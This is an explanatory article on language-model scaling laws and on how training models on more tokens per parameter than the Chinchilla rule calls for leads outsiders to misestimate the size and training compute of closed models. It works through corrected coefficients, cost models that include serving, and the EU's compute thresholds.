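# How overtraining for cheap serving distorts estimates of closed AI models' size and training compute

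## Training compute, model size and the compute-optimal rule

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. Its training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to set those values. Companies mostly publish neither figure for closed models, which they offer only as a service, so researchers and forecasters estimate both. They usually use scaling laws, empirical formulas that relate a model's quality to its size and the amount of text it was trained on. The best-known scaling law comes with a recommended ratio of text to size. Developers who expect many customers have good reason to depart from that ratio, so estimates that assume it can be wrong by a large factor.

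When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it described the model as state of the art on nearly all the benchmarks it had tested but did not give its size. In *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded from indirect evidence that the model was large, "maybe the largest yet from any vendor". It was slow, and it cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Willison also asked both models to list his open-source projects without web search. Opus named four, while Fable produced a long list with dates. He called his evidence tea-leaves, and he was right to be careful, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 listed even more of his projects than Fable did.

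Six months later, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. He added that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far less. This need not contradict Willison, because a model's size alone doesn't determine how much compute went into training it.

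### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the errors. The pretraining loss measures these errors as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2 in natural-log units corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss (about 7.4 in this example), and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two as equivalent measures.

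Post-training, mainly fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, follows pretraining and turns the raw predictor into an assistant that can write code or solve science problems. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training. Outsiders test the finished product, so post-training does affect benchmark scores.

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out a simple count. When a model with N parameters processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs about 2N FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much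 again. The total is 6N per token, and over D training tokens:

C ≈ 6ND

Serving a model needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP for each input or output token. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) uses this figure in its cost model.

The approximation is good for training. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a layer-by-layer count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and found differences of at most 10%. It is less accurate for serving because it leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones and takes more compute as the text gets longer. According to Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a model with a width of 8,192 uses as much compute on attention as on its parameters once the context reaches about 98,000 tokens.

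*UberWeb* (2026) applies 6ND to a set of open-weight models, whose parameter counts anyone can check by downloading them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B is the same size but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Each model uses about 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP per served token, so a customer who measured only the compute needed to run them could not detect the difference in training.

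Many recent models are mixtures of experts. They contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and a routing step sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters a token passes through are called active, while the total includes every stored parameter. Unused experts perform no arithmetic for that token, so N in both formulas (6ND and 2N) means active parameters. *UberWeb* follows this convention, as does *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. The two counts can differ by a factor of ten, as the commentator Alan D. Thompson notes in explaining a public table of model sizes. "Tokens per parameter" is therefore ambiguous for such a model unless the type of parameter count is specified.

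### The Chinchilla rule

With C fixed, the product of N and D is also fixed, so a developer can train a larger model only by using less text. Hoffmann and colleagues, then at DeepMind, looked for the split between model size and training text that gives the lowest loss. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways.

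First they took a range of model sizes, trained each for four different lengths, and recorded which run had the lowest loss at every level of compute. Next they fixed nine compute budgets, between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and spent each budget on models of many different sizes. Plotted against model size, the losses at one budget form a valley, and the bottom of the valley is the best size for that budget. Last, they fitted one formula to all the final losses:

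L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by a finite amount of training. Each of these terms shrinks as the model or the amount of training grows, respectively, but at a slowing rate.

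The formula can be tried on two real models. Gopher was DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a quarter of the size, with about the same compute and over four times the text. Putting their published coefficients to work gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
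| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla was predicted to lose a little performance from being smaller than Gopher and to gain more from its additional training data. As predicted, it performed better overall, scoring 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, against Gopher's 60.0%, and scoring higher on most other tests. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that these were their only two comparable runs at large scale.

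For a fixed training compute of 6ND, the formula gives the lowest loss when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. At that point, 1% more parameters would reduce loss by the same amount as 1% more tokens. For Gopher, 1% more tokens would have reduced loss about four times as much as 1% more parameters. For Chinchilla the ratio is still about 1.6, so by its own formula even Chinchilla was somewhat too large for its training compute.

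All three methods agree that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion as compute grows, so the best ratio between them stays nearly constant, but they disagree about what that ratio is. The first method gives 20.2 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model, 1.5 trillion for 67 billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for a trillion parameters, and the second gives similar results. These results led to the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla rule, which defines "compute-optimal" in most later work. The third method, a fitted formula, gives 4.1 trillion tokens at 67 billion parameters, or about 60 per parameter. Anyone who estimates a model's size using the ratio from the rule and the loss from the formula is therefore mixing two fits that differ by about a factor of three at that size, though Besiroglu and colleagues have since refitted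 the formula's coefficients in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024).

The Chinchilla rule, from Hoffmann and colleagues, replaced an earlier one from Kaplan and colleagues. Under the earlier rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, by Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, traced the disagreement to uncounted compute in the last layer, a warm-up phase that was too long and poorly tuned optimiser settings. Correcting all three gave a result close to the Chinchilla rule.

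### Overtraining, overfitting and distillation

Overtraining means training a model on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. The developer pays more for training to reach a given quality with a smaller model, which is cheaper to serve. The practice is now common. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) compiles the published counts for 257 base models (models as they stand after pretraining). The median dense model (one without experts) with 1 to 10 billion parameters was trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter, and the median between 10 and 100 billion was trained on 210. Mixtures of experts had a median of 1,640 tokens per active parameter. These medians are about 10 to 80 times the compute-optimal norm of 20.

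Some papers report overtraining as the ratio of training tokens to parameters and others as a multiple of the recommended ratio of 20, and the two are easy to confuse. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens as 32 times overtrained, meaning 32 times the recommended ratio, or about 640 tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) mistakenly puts Llama-2-7B at about 290 times the recommended ratio. That model was trained on two trillion tokens, which is roughly 290 tokens per parameter, or 14 times the recommended ratio.

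Overfitting is different from overtraining. An overfitted model has learned the peculiarities of its training texts, so it does worse on new text than on the text it has seen. This happens when a model has too little data for its size, and Kaplan and colleagues found that the penalty grows when N rises and D stays fixed. Overtraining makes overfitting less likely because it uses more data per parameter. An overtrained model could still overfit if its developer ran short of text and repeated it many times. But *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* reports experiments in which loss on unseen text kept falling through four passes over the same data, even with only 12.5 distinct tokens per parameter.

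Distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is another way to get a good model that is cheap to serve. But the 6ND estimate for the small model leaves out the compute used to train the larger one, even though the small model's scores benefit from it.

### What outsiders see and what they want

Outsiders want to estimate a closed model's parameter count (N), the number of tokens it was trained on (D) and its training compute (C). Because C ≈ 6ND, any two of these give the third. Outsiders can't observe them directly, but they can observe test scores, price, speed, the facts a model can recall and, occasionally, a published loss.

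Each observation helps estimate some of the unknowns. When Epoch AI knows little else about a closed model, it estimates the model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Price and speed depend on the number of active parameters, but also on hardware and on how the company batches requests. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of two or more. A model needs parameters to store facts, so Li uses the facts it recalls to set a lower bound on its parameter count. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) similarly uses well-known texts that models can recite to estimate their size. OpenAI published loss values for 13 of its models in November 2026, but measured them on a test set drawn from its own code, according to *Interpreting a recent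 acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026).

Nothing on that list measures D directly, so an estimator has to assume a value for it. Thompson, for example, starts with a parameter figure and a tokens-per-parameter ratio, then adjusts the result using what labs have said about hardware, training time and data.

Estimates of a model's size and training compute depend heavily on the assumed ratio of training tokens to parameters. At the Chinchilla rule's 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the ceiling McCandlish mentioned, would produce a model with about 900 billion parameters. At 1,640, the median for mixtures of experts, the same compute would produce a model with about 100 billion active parameters. If an estimator applied the Chinchilla rule to this second model, they would overstate its active size ninefold when working from its compute, and understate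 its compute by a factor of about 80 when working from its active size.

Errors of this size carry over into other work. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) examines how much of AI progress comes from scale and how much from developers' own methods. It finds that scale dominates at the frontier, but its data omit large proprietary models because their parameter and token counts are unavailable. If outsiders fill that gap with compute figures that are too high, they will credit scale with gains that came from better methods, and forecasts that extrapolate the trend will contain the same error. Epoch AI gives its estimates 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction, and cites its GPT-4 estimate as an example of the widest class.

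Laws also use training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the law firm Paul Weiss's memo *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. A model trained under the Chinchilla rule reaches that threshold at about 290 billion parameters, while a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3-8B was, would reach it at 46 billion. Developers can calculate their models' training compute using either of two methods in an annex to the guidelines of the European Commission (2025), one based on hardware and the other on architecture. Outsiders don't have the inputs to use either method on a closed model.

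The European Commission's lower threshold already takes overtraining into account. Its *General FAQ* describes 10^23 FLOP, the indicative line for counting a model as general-purpose, as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset. Under the 6ND formula, such a model would train on about 17 trillion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule would prescribe 20 billion. The threshold reflects what developers do in practice. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts drew on eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

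## Theory: why capability alone fixes neither size nor compute

Even an outsider who knew a closed model's exact pretraining loss, measured on the same text that Hoffmann and colleagues used for their scaling law, could not determine the model's size or training compute from that loss alone. Real estimators know less than this. The law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β gives one equation with two unknowns, the parameter count N and the token count D. A large model trained on few tokens and a small model trained on many can have the same loss, because the loss fixes only the sum of the size penalty A/N^α and the data penalty B/D^β.

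Suppose a developer could reach a certain loss with the least training compute by using 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. With the corrected coefficients discussed below, a model with 200 billion parameters would reach the same loss on about 1.15 trillion tokens, one with 50 billion on 5 trillion, and one with 25 billion on 36 trillion. All these pairs lie on one equal-loss curve, so they can't be distinguished by loss alone, although the largest model needs eight times as much compute per served token as the smallest.

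Estimators get a single answer from the equal-loss curve by assuming that the developer trained compute-optimally. Hoffmann and colleagues note that the compute-optimal line crosses each equal-loss curve at the point with the fewest FLOP, so the assumption is a guess that the developer wanted to reach this loss with the least possible training compute. Sardana and colleagues also fix the loss and minimise compute, but they include the compute for serving, and the model that minimises the total is smaller. If the law is right, then, an estimator who assumes optimality gets the minimum training compute that could have produced the loss.

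### The price of a smaller model

How much more depends on how far the developer moves along the curve. N₀ and D₀ are the optimal numbers of parameters and tokens at a given loss, and P and Q are the size and data penalties at that point. From the previous section, αP = βQ at the optimum, so P/Q = β/α.

Now let the developer shrink the model to N₀/k. The size penalty rises to P·k^α, so extra training has to bring the data penalty down by the same amount, from Q to Q − P(k^α − 1). Training on m times as many tokens changes the data penalty to Q/m^β. Setting the two expressions equal, dividing by Q and replacing P/Q with β/α gives:

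m = [1 − (β/α)(k^α − 1)]^(−1/β)

If a model's parameter count is divided by k and its training tokens are multiplied by m, training compute goes up by a factor of m/k, because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. Tokens per parameter go up by a factor of m·k.

The formula now depends only on α and β, not on E, A, B or the loss. Halving the model therefore raises training compute by the same percentage for a small research model as for a frontier one. In *Go smol or go home* (2023), Harm de Vries used Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents to calculate that a model half the optimal size needs 20% more compute and one a quarter of the optimal size needs 188% more.

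The formula also sets a minimum model size. As k grows, the bracket shrinks, and it reaches zero when k^α = 1 + α/β. At that size, the size penalty alone equals P + Q, the whole penalty that the target loss allows, so even infinite data would not bring a smaller model to the target. The minimum is (1 + α/β)^(1/α) times smaller than the optimal size.

All this assumes that the two penalties simply add, but some newer laws do not. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) raises the sum of the penalties to a fitted power γ and reports a significantly better fit. The derivation still holds, because equal loss still means an equal sum, but α and β have to come from the new fit. *Skaling* (2026) also couples size and data. On a set of training runs called Farseer, its error was about half as large as the Chinchilla form's within the fitted range and about a third as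 large for larger models, but barely lower at the far end of the extrapolation. The numbers below could change if a law of this kind replaces the additive one.

### The corrected exponents

The coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues published are slightly wrong. Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI discovered this when they tried to replicate the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They worked from a scatter plot in the original paper, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour, to a precision of about 0.01. This gave them 245 runs. They set aside the five with the fewest tokens per parameter, which had oddly high losses, and fitted the same formula to the other 240:

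L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original fit had two faults. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains the paper's implausibly narrow confidence intervals, since intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

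With Chinchilla's compute, the refitted formula also gives about 20 tokens per parameter, so Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods now agree. The new coefficients imply that Chinchilla itself was almost exactly compute-optimal. Porian and colleagues reached a similar ratio without fitting a loss formula. In their best-tuned experiments, on models of up to 901 million parameters, the optimum lay between 11 and 22 tokens per parameter on one dataset and between 14 and 16 on another. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how much the original results change under various perturbations and also found the guidance robust.

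Putting both pairs of exponents through the formula for m gives the following multiples of the optimal tokens and compute:

| Size relative to optimum | Tokens, refitted (0.3478, 0.3658) | Compute, refitted | Tokens, Hoffmann (0.34, 0.28) | Compute, Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.5× | 1.26× | 2.4× | 1.21× |
| 1/3 | 6.3× | 2.1× | 5.3× | 1.8× |
| 1/4 | 18× | 4.5× | 12× | 2.9× |
| 1/5 | 70× | 14× | 26× | 5.3× |
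| 1/6 | 710× | 120× | 66× | 11× |
| 1/7 | impossible | impossible | 200× | 28× |
| Smallest possible | 1/6.8 | 1/6.8 | 1/10.4 | 1/10.4 |

Only the top rows of the table are reliable. Moving β by its standard error of 0.02 changes the compute multiple at a quarter of the optimal size from 4.5 to 4.0 or 5.1, which hardly matters here. At a fifth of the optimal size, even rounding the exponents matters. The unrounded exponents give 14.1, while a similar table on the blog Educating Silicon, whose numbers match exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, gives 15.4. The limit on how small the model can be also depends heavily on the exponents. When Sardana and colleagues fitted the same formula to their own training runs, which included very long ones, they got exponents of 0.18 and 0.24, which would allow a model 22 times smaller than the optimum. Experiments would have to show whether the formula holds at such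 ratios.

The training compute needed to reach a given loss changes little with model size near the optimum, but rises steeply for much smaller models. Kaplan and colleagues had already found with their older law that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most 20% more compute. An estimator who knew the loss exactly, but the compute only to within 20%, could therefore be left with a nearly fourfold range of sizes. For much smaller models, compute stays uncertain even when size is roughly known. If other evidence puts a model at a quarter of the optimal size, give or take 20%, the refitted law implies that its training took between 2.6 and 14 times the minimum compute.

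The curve's exact position is also unknown. The multiples depend only on α and β, but finding the optimal point from a loss requires all five coefficients. With the refitted law, the minimum compute varies as (L − E)^−5.6, so an error of 0.01 in Chinchilla's loss would change the implied compute by nearly half.

Extrapolation makes this much worse. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed, and searched for alternative coefficients that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extrapolated the fits to 300 times the largest training compute in each set. At a given loss, the compute implied by equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arises because the standard procedure misses the best fit, but on synthetic data, where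 both fits were within 1% of the optimum, the factor was still 75. A frontier run of 10^26 FLOP is about 30,000 times the largest of Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed compute budgets, so using their law to convert a closed model's loss directly into FLOP would be very unreliable. The direction of the errors and their rough size relative to the optimum are more certain.

### Three errors from one assumption

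An estimator can apply the Chinchilla rule to capability, compute or size. Let r be the number of training tokens per parameter the developer actually used.

Working from capability, the estimator finds the optimal point for the observed loss, which has N₀ parameters and the minimum compute needed to reach that loss. The real model has N₀/k parameters and took m/k times as much compute, so the estimator overstates size by a factor of k and understates compute by a factor of m/k. There is no closed formula for k in terms of r, but it is easy to solve m·k = r/20 for k numerically.

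If the training compute C is known, an estimator that assumes 20 training tokens per parameter solves C = 6 × N × 20N for the parameter count N and gets N = √(C/120). If the model was overtrained at r tokens per parameter, with r above 20, its true size is √(C/(6r)), so the estimate is too high by a factor of √(r/20).

If the size is known, the estimator calculates compute as 6 × N × 20N, but the true compute is 6 × N × rN. The estimate is therefore too low by a factor of r/20.

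| Known | Estimated | Error | At 200 tokens per parameter | At 2,000 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Size | too high by k | 2.5× | 4.2× |
| Capability | Compute | too low by m/k | 1.6× | 5.6× |
| Compute | Size | too high by √(r/20) | 3.2× | 10× |
| Size | Compute | too low by r/20 | 10× | 100× |

Estimating from capability with Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents gives almost the same errors (2.6 and 4.7 for size, 1.5 and 4.5 for compute), so these errors don't depend much on which fit is right.

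Estimates based on capability are the least distorted, because capability already reflects some of the extra training. An overtrained model scores better than its size would suggest, which raises the compute estimate toward the true value. An estimate based on size alone misses the extra tokens entirely. Under the refitted law, the size error from capability is also limited to a factor of about seven, because an even smaller model could not have reached the same loss, while the other errors have no upper limit.

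The 20 in these formulas is uncertain. The refitted law's 80% confidence range for the best ratio at 10^26 FLOP and above is 4 to 40, so a model with 200 tokens per parameter could be overtrained by anywhere from 5 to 50 times. The best ratio may also depend on data quality. *Chinchilla Scaling* cites work by DeepSeek in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality data.

### Better recipes, teachers and post-training

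So far we have assumed that the closed model differs from Hoffmann and colleagues' models only in its ratio of training tokens to parameters. In practice its developer also has a different architecture, different data and several more years of experience. Any published scaling law describes one recipe for building and training a model. Porian and colleagues point out in a footnote that L(N, D) is a simplification, since there are many models of a given size and many ways to train each.

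Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compare recipes by their compute-equivalent gain. If a new recipe needs only a third of the old one's compute to match its performance, the gain is 3. To see what this does to the estimates, suppose that each parameter in the new recipe does the work of g_N parameters in the published one, and each token the work of g_D tokens. The total gain g is then g_N × g_D. If the developer also makes the model k times smaller than the new recipe's own optimum, the errors from capability become:

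estimated size / true size = k × g_N

estimated compute / true compute = g ÷ (m/k)

In the first formula, the effects of overtraining and a better recipe multiply, and both make the size estimate too high. In the second, they have opposite effects, because overtraining makes the compute estimate too low and a better recipe makes it too high. The compute estimate is right only if the gain from the better recipe, g, equals m/k, which is 1.26 for a model of half the optimal size, 2.1 for a third and 4.5 for a quarter. The estimate is too low if g is smaller than m/k and too high if it is larger.

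Gains in this range are realistic. Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts, which alone would roughly cancel the extra compute of a model a third of the optimal size. For better data, they cite estimates of up to 3, which they consider highly uncertain. But one can't simply multiply these figures. In their experiments on small models, a set of improvements that should have given a gain of 21.7 if their effects were independent gave only 7.9. Gains can also depend on scale. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs, an older type of network, was a factor of 7.9 at one loss level and 29 at a lower one.

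They also count how compute is divided between parameters and tokens as part of the recipe. In their reconstruction of progress up to 2023, moving from Kaplan and colleagues' rule to the Chinchilla rule improved training efficiency by a factor of 3.7. A developer who now trains a model at a quarter of the optimal size gives up more than that gain to make serving cheaper.

Distillation usually pushes the estimates in the same directions as a better recipe, but its effect is limited. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. When a teacher was already available, a student did better than an ordinary model of the same size and training length, but ordinary training always caught up given enough data. So distillation may help least in the most heavily overtrained models, though ordinary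 training needs more data to catch up when the student is larger. A stronger teacher also sometimes produced a worse student.

A distilled model's training compute also depends on whether one counts the teacher's. A student with 20 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula. Suppose its teacher has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Training the teacher took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and running it over the student's 10 trillion tokens takes another 4 × 10^24. The total is 10^25, about eight times the student's share. An estimate based on the student's scores could easily fall between the student's share and the total. Busbridge and colleagues found that once they included the teacher's training, distillation never beat spending the same compute on ordinary training.

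Post-training raises benchmark scores, so anyone who estimates a model's size and pretraining compute from those scores will overstate both. Estimating from the pretraining loss avoids this error.

### When the signs fail

Capability-based estimates therefore err in a predictable direction for size but not for compute. The weak point is the assumption that the developer's recipe is at least as good as the published recipe used for the estimate. If it is worse, g_N falls below 1 and counteracts the effect of overtraining on the size estimate. For a model half the size of its recipe's optimum, the estimate would be too small if each parameter contributed less than half as much as a parameter in the published recipe.

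Differences between recipes can be that large. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* compares 809 models by training compute and by score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. It estimates that Microsoft gets the same score as small developers with about one sixtieth of the compute, while DeepSeek's advantage is 2.3-fold. Even after adjusting for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

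If that spread is roughly symmetrical, a model at the 10th percentile is about 6.4 times less efficient than a typical one. If the shortfall is split evenly between parameters and tokens, the model's size estimate would be about 2.5 times too low, enough to cancel the error from training at 200 tokens per parameter. This probably overstates the problem, because the regression controls for compute but not for tokens per parameter, so some of the apparently inefficient models may be overtrained. Fine-tuning and specialisation also add to the spread. The paper's main regression includes models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but their compute figures are outsiders' estimates, so using them as a test here would be circular. A second version of the regression without such estimates gives similar results.

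The recipe used for comparison matters most. A leading lab in 2026 is very unlikely to train less efficiently than DeepMind did in 2022, so an estimate based on Hoffmann and colleagues' law should almost always overstate the size of such a lab's overtrained model. An estimate based on other recent models instead compares the lab with the average developer of the day. Many labs must be less efficient than that average, so this kind of estimate could understate the size of their models.

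A developer can also undertrain a model, giving it too many parameters for its data. DeepMind trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on about one token per parameter. An estimator who assumed optimal training and used the loss that the refitted law predicts for Gopher would infer only about 47 billion parameters and half the true compute. Undertraining reverses the size error but not the compute error, since any departure from the optimum takes extra compute to reach the same loss. Few developers would undertrain a model for heavy use today, but one that was short of good data might.

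For a mixture-of-experts model, the conclusion that size estimates are too high holds only for active parameters. If a model stores ten times as many parameters as it uses for each token, an estimate of four times the active count is only 40% of the total.

None of these complications changes the direction of the error when an estimate starts from known compute or known size. The formulas for those estimates don't use loss or test scores, so the quality of the training recipe can affect them only by changing the optimal ratio. If the developer used more than 20 tokens per parameter, an estimator who assumes 20 will overestimate the model's size from its compute and underestimate its compute from its size.

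## Cost models: why labs overtrain and by how much

A developer pays for a model's parameters once in training and then again each time a customer uses the model. The Chinchilla rule counts only the first bill. Sardana and colleagues added the second. If customers will send and receive S tokens over the model's lifetime, the developer should choose the parameter count N and the training tokens D that minimise

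6ND + 2NS

while keeping the loss L(N, D) at a chosen target. A served token takes a third as much compute as a training token, so the two bills are equal when customers use three tokens for every token of training.

The best model gets smaller as S grows. Serving compute falls in exact proportion to N, while training compute rises only slightly near the optimum, so the first reductions in size are almost free. For much smaller models, the extra training cancels the saving. The two effects balance where

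αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) × (1 + S/(3D))

With no customers, S is zero and this is the ordinary compute-optimal condition. With customers, an extra 1% of parameters has to reduce the loss by more than an extra 1% of training tokens would, because extra parameters raise the cost of both training and serving, while extra tokens raise only the cost of training.

Sardana and colleagues prove that the problem has no general closed solution, so they solve it numerically. Relative to the compute-optimal model, though, the answer depends only on how many tokens customers use for each token in that model's training set. The refitted exponents, with 20 tokens per parameter as the starting point, give:

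| Served tokens ÷ compute-optimal training tokens | Best size relative to optimum | Tokens per parameter | Serving compute ÷ training compute | Saving in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 37 | 0.24 | 4% |
| 10 | 44% | 150 | 1.0 | 34% |
| 100 | 28% | 850 | 2.8 | 64% |

In Sardana and colleagues' main example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Their law says that a 7-billion-parameter model can match it with about twice as much training text:

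| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 577 billion | 1.24 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.5 × 10^22 | 5.2 × 10^22 |
| Serving compute (FLOP) | 5.2 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Total (FLOP) | 9.7 × 10^22 | 8.0 × 10^22 |

The smaller model saves 17% overall, and its serving savings offset its extra training after about 590 billion served tokens. The larger model's 577 billion training tokens come to 44 per parameter, not 20, because Sardana and colleagues used Hoffmann and colleagues' original fitted formula rather than Epoch AI's refit. With the refit, the 13-billion-parameter model would need only about 260 billion training tokens, so serving would make up more of the total and switching to the smaller model would save 28%.

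### From operations to dollars

Counting FLOP assumes that all arithmetic costs the same, but chips run much less efficiently when a model is generating answers than when it is being trained. The model generates an answer one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. The model can read a prompt in a single pass, at close to training efficiency.

Sardana and colleagues therefore divide the FLOPs for training, reading prompts and generating output by the share of the chips' peak speed that each achieves, then multiply by the price of the hardware. They assume 50% of peak for training and for reading prompts, and 1% for generating. They price training chips at $1.50 an hour and serving chips at $1.10, and assume the serving chips run twice as fast because they use 8-bit numbers. Under these assumptions, an output token costs about six times as much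 as a training token, even though it takes only a third as many FLOPs. For their average request, with 70 tokens in and 215 out, counting dollars instead of FLOPs has the same effect on the best model size as multiplying the traffic by 14.

Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. Minimising FLOP gives a model with 41.6 billion parameters trained on 7.92 trillion tokens, or about 190 tokens per parameter. Minimising dollars instead gives 21.5 billion parameters and 27 trillion tokens, or about 1,260 tokens per parameter, and cuts the lifetime cost from $51.5 million to $23.8 million.

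This result depends mostly on the 1% figure, which is close to a worst case. A busy service can use its chips far more efficiently by processing many customers' requests together. If generation reached 15% of peak, the cheaper chips and 8-bit arithmetic would offset the remaining inefficiency, and the dollar calculation would give nearly the same answer as the FLOP one. An outsider would therefore need to know how efficiently a lab runs its servers, even if they knew its traffic exactly.

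### Many attempts at one question

Sardana and colleagues assume the model answers each request once. A developer can also have the model try a question many times and keep an answer that passes a check. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, which Nicholas Roberts and colleagues published in April 2026, accounts for these repeated attempts in its Train-to-Test laws.

These laws have three variables: the parameters N, the training tokens D and the number of attempts q. The developer has one budget for training and another for answering, and wants the best performance that both allow:

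minimise L(N, D, q), with 6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nq ≤ C_inf

The answering budget C_inf is the compute available per served token across all attempts. At 140 billion FLOP, it covers one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model or ten by a 7-billion-parameter model. If the large model gets a question right 40% of the time and attempts are independent, the small one needs only a 5% success rate per attempt to have the same chance of at least one correct answer.

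Roberts and colleagues model the benefit in two ways. One adds a term to the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D, q) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/q^γ

A larger model allows fewer attempts, so the last term grows with N, which makes the optimal model smaller. The other approach directly predicts the chance of at least one correct answer. It lets difficulty vary between questions, because applying the formula for repeated attempts to the average success rate would overstate the gain.

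This problem doesn't involve the number of customers, so a model with few users should still be overtrained if its developer plans to spend a fixed amount of compute on each answer and can divide it among many attempts. This reason for overtraining is separate from the one in Sardana and colleagues' formula.

Both approaches give ratios far above Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, and the one based on accuracy gives the higher ratios. No single ratio can replace Chinchilla's, because the best ratio varies with the task and the budgets. At a training budget of 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP, the best overtrained models on the eight test tasks ranged from 37 million parameters (about 3,100 tokens per parameter) to 149 million (about 190). The 37-million-parameter size was best on six of the eight tasks.

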